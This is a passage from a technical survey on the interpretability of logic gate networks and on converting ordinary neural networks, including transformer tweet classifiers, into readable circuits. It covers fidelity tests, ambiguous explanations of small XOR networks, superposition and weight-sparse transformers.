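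They kept the copies of each convolution tree identical, even at the edges of the image, where some inputs are always 0. A tool that only minimized circuit size would have simplified the edge copies, making them harder for an analyst to match to the rest.

Standard synthesis preserves the output for every combination of input bits, including combinations that can't occur. For example, if a gate computes "brighter than 0.5" AND "brighter than 0.25" for the same pixel, its output always equals the first input. The gate is redundant, but a tool without information about the thermometer code will keep it. With three thresholds per value, only four of the eight bit patterns are possible. Giving the tool the list of possible patterns might shrink the circuit further, leaving an analyst fewer gates to explain.

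An engineer who knows that the network picks the class with the highest score can remove more gates. In a network trained with their noisy method, Yousefi and colleagues found gates that always output 1 mainly in the last layer, where almost every class had several. If each of the ten classes has at least three such gates, an engineer can delete three per class. Every score falls by three, so the network still picks the same class. A synthesis tool that has to preserve the scores can't make this change.

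### Simulating a circuit to detect memorisation

Circuit simulation can also be used to look for overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples but worse on new ones, often because it has memorised some of them. In *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019) tried to detect it using only the gates and the training data. They started from an extreme case, a circuit that stores every training image with its label. For each image, such a circuit has a wire that is 1 for that image and 0 for all the others.

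Their method, counterfactual simulation, runs all 60,000 MNIST training images through a circuit and counts how often each wire is 0 or 1. A value that occurs at most l times counts as rare. In a second run, whenever a wire would take a rare value, the simulator flips it. This lowers accuracy on the training images, and a larger drop suggests more overfitting. For the circuit that stores every image, accuracy drops to chance even with l = 1.

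Chatterjee and Mishchenko tested the method on three ordinary networks with the same architecture. They rounded the weights to 8 bits and compiled each network into a circuit of 35 to 52 million gates:

| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Fall in accuracy at l = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes through the data | 97% | 97% | 1.4 points |
| 100 passes | 99.90% | 98.24% | About 20 points |
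| 300 passes, random labels | 91.27% | 9.73% | About 45 points |

The method ranked the three networks correctly without any information about neurons or layers. A typical run took less than ten minutes on one processor, so it would also be practical for the largest existing logic gate network. Surprisingly, in the network with random labels, about 90% of the training images didn't produce a value on any wire that was unique to that image, so the network hadn't simply stored its examples one by one.

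The result also depends on how the circuit is built. For example, a function of three bits that always equals the first, a, can be built as a plain wire or as an OR of four ANDs, one for each combination of b and c with a = 1. Each AND outputs 1 for only one of the eight possible inputs, so with l = 1 the simulator turns all four off and the output is always 0. The plain wire is unaffected. Using different multipliers in the MNIST circuits or leaving out XOR gates also changed the results. Comparisons between different kinds of model failed, since a random forest that had memorised random labels lost accuracy more slowly than the neural network trained for two passes.

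These circuits were ordinary networks converted to gates, and the method has apparently not been tried on networks trained as gates. It might be more informative there, because the gates would come directly from training rather than from a compiler's method of building a multiplier. A rare value would then indicate a gate that matters for only a few images, which an analyst with limited time could leave until last.

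### Labels and what they hide

Even if the tools worked and produced a tidy list of modules, the analyst would still have to do the sensemaking, the step that Karadağ and colleagues call largely unexplored. In the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that interpretability is all about this step, and that models with a clean logical structure have no advantage in it.

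In Wentworth's example of a small causal model, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The words make the model look easy to understand, but its mathematics doesn't use them. The same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing the words with random strings would make the model look much less readable without changing its content.

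The argument then rests on Wentworth's view that interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. If that is right, the words had already supplied the answer. Working out what an unlabelled node stands for is the same kind of problem as working out what a neuron stands for. Adding a label doesn't solve it, because a node called "tree" may not reliably correspond to trees.

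Netlists fit this description well. Yue and Jha's medical rules are readable largely because their inputs have names. In an image classifier, the pixels and classes have names, but the thousands or millions of gates between them do not.

One reader of the post objected that the number of parts matters too. A probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, both are hopeless. Gate networks have a mixed record by this standard. On MNIST they need far fewer parts than an MLP of similar accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the best one has over 200 times as many gates as ResNet-20 has weights, and is less accurate.

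Another reader argued that a model's structure limits what it can do. Inference in a probabilistic network combines local constraints in a set way, while a neural network can perform almost any computation. Finding that a neural network did this kind of inference would be major progress, but anyone using a probabilistic network already knows that theirs does. A reply in the thread partly accepted this, but added that both kinds of network are circuits if the inference procedure is ignored. The reader's argument barely applies to logic gate networks. Each gate is tightly constrained, but enough gates can compute any Boolean function, so knowing the gate types rules out hardly any algorithm.

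Other commenters thought the real difference was between designed and learned systems. People who build a system piece by piece give each piece a job they can state, whereas end-to-end training sets a goal only for the whole system. One commenter said the Unity game engine is too complex for any one person to understand but still far more interpretable than a learned network. Large chips are similar, because their designers keep track of millions of gates through a hierarchy of named modules. By this standard, a logic gate network belongs with neural networks, because gradient descent chose its gates.

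### Millions of gates and the unexplained remainder

In 2025, Caleb Biddulph raised the question for logic gate networks, citing the five-gate checkerboard circuit. Biddulph wrote that a person can in principle understand everything about how such a network works. Someone who studied an ordinary network trained on the same problem could probably work out an outline, but it would take much longer, and they could never be sure whether the "error terms" of their explanation hid further computation.

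A critic replied that logic gate networks are too large to be substantially more interpretable. Both kinds of network have millions of nodes, so any useful explanation has to work at a higher level of abstraction.

The critic's point weakens Biddulph's, because an ordinary network's weights and arithmetic also describe it completely at the lowest level. An unexplained remainder appears only when someone summarises the network. Nobody needs a summary of five gates, but people do need one for millions, and a summary such as "these 5,000 gates detect wheels" will be wrong about what the gates do on some images.

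Gates still have an advantage when the summary is a circuit, such as an adder, because a solver may then be able to prove that the summary accounts for everything the gates do. It can't do this for "detects wheels", because nobody has a formula for wheels. The strength of Biddulph's argument therefore depends on how many parts of a learned netlist have an exact description, which the hardware tools would also test.

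Another participant linked to Wentworth's essay. Biddulph agreed that knowing the connections is nearly useless without labels, but argued that having both is much better and that sparse, clearly defined connections are easier to trace. This seems right, although it implies that the gate form helps with the easier half of the problem, tracing connections.

Biddulph also proposed several small experiments. One was to distil ordinary networks into gates, which *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* has since done, mainly to improve accuracy. Another was to train networks that reuse groups of gates, as an eight-bit adder reuses one-bit adders, which would give hardware tools the repeated modules they need. A third was to test whether language models can write accurate, intuitive explanations of Boolean circuits.

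Efe and colleagues have partly answered the last question for designed circuits. In one of their recoveries, the language model named its variables `lanes`, `phase` and `shift_en`. The formal proof covers every operation on these variables but not their names. An engineer who knows how people design such circuits can judge whether `shift_en` is a good name for a signal that enables shifting. A language model could give an equally convincing but wrong name to a group of gates that gradient descent selected, and the proof would still hold.

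## Conversion experiments: turning ordinary networks into gates

Most neural networks in use were not designed to become circuits, but an engineer can still convert one after training. Translating its floating-point arithmetic directly into gates gives an exact but enormous circuit. In conversion experiments, researchers therefore try to produce a much smaller circuit that behaves like the network on realistic inputs. The smaller circuit is easier to study, but it may not work the same way internally as the network.

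### Minimising one neuron

Take a neuron with real-valued weights that reads three bits and fires when 0.9a + 0.5b − 0.6c is at least 0.4. Its full truth table simplifies to

(a AND b) OR (a AND NOT c) OR (b AND NOT c)

Now suppose that the training data only ever produce four of the eight input patterns:

| a b c | Weighted sum | Neuron | Occurs in the data? | Minimised circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
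| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | −0.6 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0.5 | 1 | No | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | −0.1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0.3 | 0 | No | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1.4 | 1 | No | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Yes | 1 |

Logic designers call the other four rows "don't-cares", because a minimiser may assign either output to each of them. The shortest formula that fits the observed rows is "a", so the neuron becomes a wire. The wire matches the neuron on every pattern in the data but differs from it on two of the four that never occurred.

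*NullaNet* (Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram, 2018) applied this old idea from logic design to trained neural networks. Its digit classifiers had ordinary weights, but each hidden neuron could output only two values. A neuron with 100 binary inputs has 2^100 possible input patterns, but 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. The method records which patterns make the neuron fire and which don't, treats all the rest as don't-cares, and searches for a short OR of ANDs that fits the recorded patterns. Synthesis tools then merge logic that several neurons share.

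In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, converting the second and third layers raised MNIST accuracy from 96.89% to 97.01%. Converting one layer of a small convolutional network lowered accuracy from 98.21% to 97.92%. Ordinary versions of the two networks scored 98.27% and 99.00%, so restricting the neurons to two output values reduced accuracy more than the conversion did.

However, the resulting circuit was large. The two converted layers used 112,173 of an FPGA's logic modules, or about 560 per neuron. That is more than a binarized neuron with 100 inputs would need, since it takes about 500 two-input gates and one module can do the work of more than one such gate. The converted neurons also lack the regular counter that makes binarized neurons easy for a reader to recognise.

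Guo (2025), in *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs*, points out that a circuit minimised this way may differ from the network on inputs that weren't used to build it. LogicNets avoids this problem because each of its neurons has few enough inputs to list every combination in a table. Nazemi and colleagues compared accuracies but didn't report how often the circuit and the network gave the same answer.

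### Turning attention into tables

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pose another problem because some of their multiplications have no fixed weight to build into a table. Both factors depend on the input. These multiplications occur in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the pieces of text that the network processes. Each token has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first draws on the second. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

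Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, converted two complete transformers, including their attention layers: DistilGPT2 (6 blocks, 82 million weights) and BERT-base (12 blocks, 109 million weights). Each block is an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. Both models had been trained further to label tweets with one of four emotions, using 3,257 training tweets.

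In the circuit, each token has one discrete state before every block instead of a long list of activations. It also has a fixed code that depends only on which word piece it is. Each head translates the state and the fixed code into short query and key codes, and small tables give an integer score for each query-key pair, adjusted for position. The tables have a few hundred entries per head, so a program can minimise them exactly.

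Ordinary attention blends information from all the tokens in proportion to their scores, whereas the circuit either selects a token or leaves it out. With order selection, a head selects every token whose score is close to the highest. Rule selection uses no scores, and a head selects tokens by applying a learned rule to their codes and positions.

Small counters then produce yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as "head 3 selects at least two tokens in state 7". Rules of the form "if these predicates hold, move to state 12" give each token its state for the next block. To find the rules, Li and colleagues again record which combinations occur in the data and leave the rest as don't-cares, but they also treat some exceptions to the rules as noise. After the last block, each predicate that holds for one designated token adds integer votes for or against the classes, and the class with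 the highest total is the prediction.

They replaced the last block first and worked back towards the input. By the time they reached a block, the circuit above it was finished, so they could tell which states that circuit treated alike and merge them. After each replacement, they retrained the remaining ordinary blocks to compensate for the frozen circuit's errors. Finally, they built a lookup table of the first state and codes for every word piece at every position.

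Every step used only training tweets that the original network labelled correctly (3,032 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT), because a small circuit has limited capacity and shouldn't use it to copy mistakes. *NeuroRule* (2026), by contrast, fits rules to a network's outputs instead of the correct labels, and reports that this can reduce overfitting.

### Accuracy, agreement and size

The table below gives results on 1,421 test tweets, averaged over three conversions for each circuit. Agreement is the share of tweets that a model labels the same way as the original network. The bag of word pieces is a model that adds up one weight per word piece for each class and ignores word order.

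| Model | DistilGPT2: accuracy | Agreement | BERT: accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | – | 77.8% | – |
| Circuit, order selection | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit, rule selection | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Bag of word pieces | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

With order selection, both circuits beat the bag of word pieces, though DistilGPT2's by only 2.5 points. Rule selection is supposed to be more readable, since every step before the final vote is a rule, but it does much worse than the bag of word pieces on DistilGPT2 and about as well on BERT.

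Li and colleagues report the size of the circuits in literals (single conditions within a rule or table) and don't state the number of rules. With order selection, the rules that change a token's state have 12,006 literals for DistilGPT2 and 24,820 for BERT. The one such rule they print has five literals, so if it is typical, there are about 2,400 such rules for DistilGPT2 and 5,000 for BERT. The code and score tables add 228,000 literals for DistilGPT2, and the final vote can use 2,475 predicates. With rule selection, the state-changing rules shrink to 6,163 literals and the vote to 281 predicates.

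A hardware description of the circuit gives exactly the same results as the software version. Li and colleagues estimate that an FPGA card would label a tweet in 1 to 2 microseconds with the DistilGPT2 circuit, compared with 890 microseconds for the original network on a graphics processor.

### One decision, traced

The paper traces one decision of the DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection. The tweet is "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, and the circuit correctly labels it as sadness, 1,909 votes ahead of joy. Of the predicates that can vote, 73 hold for this tweet. These three have the most influence:

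| Predicate | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a token in state A | +127 | −57 |
| Head 0 selects at least two tokens in state B | +94 | −53 |
| Head 8 selects a token in state A | +82 | −58 |

The token in state A is the second half of the emoji, which the tokenizer splits in two. It reached that state through this rule in the block before:

```
    head 8 selects a token in state C
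AND head 11 selects a token in state C
AND head 10 selects a token in state D
AND some head selects a token with code X
AND NOT (head 4 selects a token in state E)
 →  state A
```

Heads 8 and 11 select "cry". State C also covers "miss" and fragments of "depression" and "anxiety", so it seems to represent something like distress. Head 10 selects the emoji, and code X belongs to "exhausted", "feel" and "miss". So the circuit combines the emoji with the words around it, which a bag of word pieces can't do.

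This is more than anyone could read directly from DistilGPT2's weights, but it is only part of the explanation. The three predicates account for 471 of the 1,909 votes, so most of the lead comes from the other 70 predicates and the classes' starting scores. The trace also covers only the last two of six blocks, so it doesn't show how rules in the earlier blocks put "cry" in state C.

### Distillation into logic networks

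Distillation leaves the original network intact and uses it as a teacher to train a second network, the student. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, by Hee Yun Suh and Niraj Jha, uses small MLPs as teachers and Yue and Jha's gate networks for tabular data as students. Each student learned from the correct labels and from its teacher's class probabilities, which include the probability the teacher assigned to each wrong answer.

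These probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, so the method first softens them by dividing the teacher's class scores by a temperature T. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. With T = 2, they give 67%, 24% and 9%. The student then minimises

α × T² × (divergence from the teacher's softened probabilities) + (1 − α) × (ordinary loss on the correct label)

where α sets the weight of the teacher. Suh and Jha hoped that these soft targets would provide a more informative gradient at the output.

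They tested four variants on 20 datasets. Two used the teacher throughout training and differed in how α and T were chosen. Of the other two, one used the teacher only while training the gates, and the other only while training the connections. With the best variant for each dataset, distillation improved balanced accuracy on 17 datasets, made no difference on two and reduced it on one. The largest gain was on liver disease, from 59.38% to 74.93%.

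However, choosing the best of four results on the test data exaggerates the benefit of distillation. Each variant beat the undistilled network on only 9 to 11 of the 20 datasets, and the average change in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +0.9 points. The large gain on liver disease came from a single run, while the other three variants reached 59.9% to 64.0%. The clearest practical benefit may be faster training. On a larger income dataset, distillation removed the need to search for good training settings, which cut training from 13 hours to 3 with almost no loss of accuracy.

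A much better teacher did not always produce a better student. On the stroke data, the teacher scored 94.9% and the undistilled gate network 77.3%, but the best distilled network scored only 75.4%. On the pancreatic cancer data, the teacher was 27 points ahead, and distillation gained 0.4 points. Better targets didn't close the gap, which suggests that the main obstacle there is what gates can represent or learn.

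On three datasets, the best student was more accurate than its teacher, so it can't simply have copied the teacher's decisions. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that ordinary student networks also often disagree with their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

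Suh and Jha report accuracy but not how often the distilled model, the student, agrees with its teacher. They show how to trace a student's diagnosis of hepatitis C for one patient, who gets eight votes for disease and seven for health. The trace explains the student's decision exactly, but the teacher may have used different evidence.

### Does the circuit explain the original network?

A simplified stand-in can produce the same outputs as a network through a different mechanism, which Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. Finding or not finding a mechanism in the stand-in therefore doesn't show whether the network has it.

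*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model that copies its input bit to two internal wires, A and B, and outputs 1 if either wire is 1. A circuit with only wire A matches the model's output for every input. But if an experimenter forces B to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.

Don't-care minimisation would produce this kind of circuit. Because A and B are always equal, the patterns 01 and 10 never occur, and "A OR B" shrinks to "A". Li and colleagues likewise merge predicates that are equal on all the data. If a network has a backup mechanism, this step can delete it without changing any labels.

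Their training method also weakens the link to the original network. On the tweets they used, the network's label is by definition the correct one, so the labels don't show how the network differs from any other accurate classifier. DistilGPT2's first block also went through five rounds of retraining before its own conversion, so the states found there describe an altered network.

Replacing one to three blocks of DistilGPT2 raised accuracy from 74.7% to between 75.2% and 75.7%, while agreement with the original network fell to between 82% and 91%. By the end of the conversion, the DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection disagreed with the network on 30.5% of the test tweets. The 8.2-point difference in their accuracy would account for only about a quarter of that disagreement.

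There is also evidence that the circuits retain some of the original models' behavior. On 2,000 tweets from unrelated tasks, the order-selection circuit agreed with DistilGPT2 62.1% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the bag of word pieces. For BERT, the figures were 59.1% and 46.3%. Word weights alone can't explain this advantage, which is much larger than the circuits' advantage on the emotion tweets.

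The filter on training tweets may not be the main problem, since it seems to have had little effect on how closely the circuits match the networks. When Li and colleagues repeated the conversion with the network's mistakes included, agreement fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points on the emotion tweets and rose in three of four cases on the unrelated tweets. These differences are small and come from single runs.

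High agreement on familiar data wouldn't settle the question either. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets and then simplified their attention, for example by replacing keys and queries with a few typical values. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on familiar bracket patterns but diverged from them on new ones. When each token could attend to only one other token, one simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so someone studying it would have overestimated the original.

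### A test that could settle it

A better test compares what happens when an experimenter changes the inside of both models. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a way to measure this. The experimenter runs both models on one input, replaces part of their internal state with the corresponding part from a second input, and compares the outputs. Fidelity is

F = 1 − average of d(network after the swap, circuit after the matching swap)

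where d can be 0 if the two labels agree and 1 if they don't. The average covers a stated range of inputs and swaps.

The tweet circuits suit this test because they keep the original network's tokens and blocks. The experimenter could replace the emoji's state in the crying tweet with the state of a token from a cheerful tweet. In the original DistilGPT2, before any retraining, they would copy the activations of the same token at the same block. If state A plays the role inferred from the trace, both models should change their labels in the same cases. The tweets should include some that the network gets wrong. By the bound that Asiaee uses, 738 random swaps, if that number is fixed in advance, would give F to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues don't report such an experiment, though it would be small.

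A perfect score still wouldn't be enough. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that an experimenter must also disturb the parts of the network that the circuit leaves out, to check that they have no influence. This test would expose a deleted backup like wire B.

The tweet circuits would already fail some stricter tests of their outputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a stand-in to reach at least 0.8 on Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The value of κ can't exceed the plain agreement rate, which is at most 71.1% for these circuits.

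Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, stay closer to the original network by first translating it into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if the network's normalization steps are linear. The resulting program is enormous, so they remove parts that have little causal effect and replace others with simple standard operations. They accept the simplified program only if its predictions match the original network's on at least 90% of inputs.

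They tried this on small transformers trained on formal tasks such as copying and bracket matching. The method often found a short, readable program for models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. It failed on models that didn't, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these models use more entangled mechanisms. If so, some networks may have no short circuit that is also faithful, and a converter that produces a short circuit from such a network will have changed its mechanism.

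## Controlled comparisons: what continuous values add to the difficulty

Nobody knows the true algorithm inside a tweet classifier, so it is hard to tell whether a readable circuit has captured it. Small logic functions make better test cases because researchers know the right output for every input, and the networks can be small enough to try every possible explanation.

### Many explanations for one XOR

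In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation. They trained tiny ordinary networks, with two inputs and two hidden layers, to compute functions such as XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

One search starts from the network. It tests every sub-network and keeps those that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. It then looks for ways to assign each remaining neuron a logic gate consistent with that neuron's activations.

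The other search starts from a formula, such as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and looks for neurons that could hold the values of its inner gates. It tests each candidate by swapping activations between inputs, as in Asiaee's test, and accepts it only if the output changes exactly as the formula predicts for every pair.

In a network with three neurons per hidden layer, the first search found 85 perfect sub-networks with an average of 536 gate assignments each, or about 45,500 in total. The second search tested only two formulas, but both passed, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

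For one sub-network of a similar network, the paper lists all 24 gate assignments, which show where the ambiguity comes from. One neuron in the first hidden layer has three levels of activation:

| Inputs | Activation | Read as a bit, cut at −0.003 | Read as a bit, cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | High | 1 | 1 |
| 01 or 10 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND | NOR |

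A Boolean description needs a cut between "off" and "on". This neuron and its neighbour have the same three levels, so each can be cut in two places. XOR is "NAND but not NOR", so either neuron can be read as the NAND as long as the other is read as the NOR.

Many of the other differences are only in name. A neuron in the next layer reads these two, and for one cut it appears in the list as either "NOT NAND" or "neither NAND nor NOR". These give different outputs only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. If we ignore such differences, the 24 assignments reduce to six.

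The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of formula placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one gate assignment. These counts are too low because the search skipped the largest sub-networks to save time.

Longer training made little difference to the number of explanations, but training one network on several functions at once reduced it, up to about four functions. Large networks have many tasks and perhaps less spare capacity for each, so tiny networks with a single task may exaggerate the problem. But the problem remained in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

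They also point out that several explanations can be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. For reverse engineering, however, it matters whether a particular neuron is a NAND or a NOR.

### What a netlist settles

The experiments didn't include logic gate networks, but we can work out which of these ambiguities would remain. Each wire in a netlist has two values, so there is only one place to cut. The gate's truth table also covers input pairs that never occur, so it determines which name applies, and the 24 assignments would become one.

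Redundancy would remain, since a netlist can also contain a duplicate wire that an analyst could delete without changing any output. But the netlist shows both copies, so the redundancy is a problem only for someone who wants a smaller explanation than the full list of gates.

Larger explanations bring back a choice. Take the five gates of a full adder with inputs a, b and c:

```
p     = a XOR b
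g     = a AND b
sum   = p XOR c
t     = p AND c
carry = g OR t
```

An analyst can describe the five gates of a full adder as two half adders, {p, g} and {sum, t}, joined by an OR. It is equally correct to say that p and sum compute whether the number of 1s is odd, while p, g, t and carry compute a majority vote. The second description groups the gates differently and puts p in both groups. Even if each gate can belong to only one group, there are 52 ways to divide five gates into groups and 115,975 ways to divide ten. Most are useless, but the netlist doesn't mark the useful ones.

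This ambiguity is milder than the one in the XOR network. Both descriptions of the adder agree on the value of every wire for every input, and on what would happen if someone forced a wire to a different value, whereas the NAND and NOR readings of the XOR network disagree about whether the same neuron is on. Approximate descriptions such as "these gates detect wheels" bring back real disagreements, and neither kind of network comes with labels of that sort.

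### Counting Boolean neurons

*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) compares a gate network that learns both its gates and its wiring with ordinary ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each network had to learn the complete truth table of a randomly generated formula, and counted as correct only if it got every row right.

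The gate network learned 97.1% of the formulas, while the ReLU networks learned between 98.7% and 99.9%, depending on their size. The team then ran every possible input through each network and counted the units that took at most two different values. All units in the gate network did, by design. In the ReLU networks, about 11% of the units in the first hidden layer did, and the average across the hidden layers was about 20%.

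The two kinds of network were nearly equally accurate, so most units in an accurate network for a Boolean task don't have to be Boolean. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous values, because the networks also differ in fan-in, wiring and training method. Both networks were trained on every row of the truth table, so their scores don't measure accuracy on new inputs. The gate network's score seems to have been measured before hardening, because the evaluation rounds its outputs at 0.5, and a hardened circuit wouldn't need rounding.

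The two-value test is also strict, since a unit with the levels 0, 1 and 2 fails it even if the next layer only uses whether the unit is above 0. To allow for this, the team also converted each unit's output to a bit, set to 1 whenever the output was at least as high as it was for the all-zero input. Nearly half of the first-layer units then exactly matched a single input or a two-input gate.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the exact matches across the networks were the constant 1. The conversion rule itself produces many of these constants. A ReLU unit's output can't go below 0, so if it is 0 for the all-zero input, the rule assigns the unit a 1 for every input.

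### An ordinary network compiled from gates

A unit with three levels can also be part of an exact gate. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) constructs ReLU networks in which every part has a known logical function. The method learns a Boolean circuit from examples and then translates it into a ReLU network, without using gradient descent at either step.

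It learns the circuit by comparing training examples that differ in one bit to estimate which bits affect the answer most. It then builds a small truth table for the most influential bits, settling conflicts by majority vote, and a logic minimiser turns the table into an OR of ANDs. The next round does the same for the remaining errors, and XOR combines each correction with the result so far.

The translation replaces each gate with a few ReLU units. An OR takes two of them, and the next layer subtracts one from the other:

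| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit in the third column takes three values, so it would fail the two-value test even though the pair is exactly an OR gate. Ghoukasian and Kratsios therefore claim that groups of units, but not necessarily every unit, have a logical meaning. Counting Boolean units can miss logic that is spread over several units, and nobody has measured how much of such logic gradient descent produces.

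These networks are easy to read because they come with a list of their modules. Someone who received only the weights would first have to find the pairs of units, as a hardware engineer has to find the adders in a netlist. The logical meaning also holds only when the inputs are 0 or 1, and further training by gradient descent can destroy it.

The readable form is often less accurate. Compiled networks were compared with ReLU networks of the same shape, trained by gradient descent, in 11 settings where the targets were random functions that depended on some of 12 to 23 input bits. The ReLU networks were more accurate in seven settings and the compiled networks in four. The compiled networks did best when the method could select exactly as many bits as the function depended on. With 1,000 examples of functions that depended on 8 of 15 bits, they scored 99.3%, against 72.7% for the ReLU networks.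 But given all 2^20 rows of a truth table, the ReLU network scored 100% and the compiled one 91.8%.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

Ordinary networks may also be hard to read because a set of neurons can compute many more gates than it has neurons. Researchers call this computation in superposition. A standard example is the universal AND, which *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines as the circuit that takes m bits and returns the AND of every pair. For 1,000 bits, a netlist needs at least 499,500 gates, one for each pair.

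A layer needs far fewer neurons if only a few of the bits are 1 at any time. Suppose at most two bits are 1 at once. One neuron fires when at least two of a, b and c are 1, and another fires when at least two of a, b and d are 1. Both fire only when a and b are the two active bits. On its own, the first neuron is polysemantic, because it also fires for a with c and for b with c.

The same idea works on a larger scale. Each of 150 neurons reads a random selection of about two thirds of the 1,000 bits and fires when at least two of the bits it reads are 1. To compute whether a and b are both 1, the next layer checks whether all of the roughly 67 neurons that read both bits are firing. This can go wrong only if some third bit, c, is also an input to every one of those neurons.

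A given neuron reads a and b but not c with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. There are about 500 million ways to choose the pair and the third bit, so the expected number of choices for which no neuron does this is

500 million × (23/27)^150 ≈ 0.018

A random selection therefore works at least 98% of the time, and the 150 neurons carry enough information for all 499,500 ANDs. This count excludes the work of reading the answers, which the next layer's weights do. If many bits were 1 at once, nearly every neuron would fire and the scheme would fail.

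The neurons in this example output only 0 or 1, so computation in superposition doesn't require continuous values. A binarized network could do the same, with a weight of +1 for each bit in a neuron's selection and −1 for the rest. The scheme does need high fan-in, because each neuron must read hundreds of bits. It can't reduce the number of two-input gates, because 499,500 different outputs need at least 499,500 gates in any arrangement. Continuous values may still help an ordinary network when more bits are active, because a neuron's output can show how far its input exceeds the threshold.

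Superposition can shrink a network only so far. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds on the size of networks that compute in superposition. In the case they study, which is harder than the example, the inputs and outputs also share neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network trained on the universal AND, describes their result as an exponential gap, meaning that a layer can store exponentially more features than a network of the same size can compute.

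The weights can't shrink as much as the number of neurons. Suppose a network has to compute 1,000 particular ANDs out of the 499,500 possible. Recording which ones takes about 10,400 bits, and the weights have to contain that information however few neurons there are. A plain netlist, with two ten-bit addresses per gate, would use 20,000 bits. An analyst therefore has roughly as much to learn from either form, but the netlist lists the pairs one by one, while in the network the analyst has to work out each pair from connections that also serve many others.

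### Sparse weights, continuous values

If high fan-in lets neurons mix many gates, removing connections should make a network easier to read even when its values stay continuous. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) tested this by training small language models on Python code and setting all but the largest weights to 0 after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

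They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a single or a double quote should close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall.

Both models used continuous values, so the sixteenfold difference must have another cause, probably sparse weights. The sparse models also kept only a quarter of their activations non-zero, which may have contributed.

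The circuit for closing strings has 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The parts involved have only 41 connections in total, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task.

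The quote neuron is close to a bit, since only its sign matters, but the circuit that closes lists uses a continuous value. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and the size of the average represents how deeply the lists are nested. A second head compares this average with a threshold to choose between one closing bracket and two.

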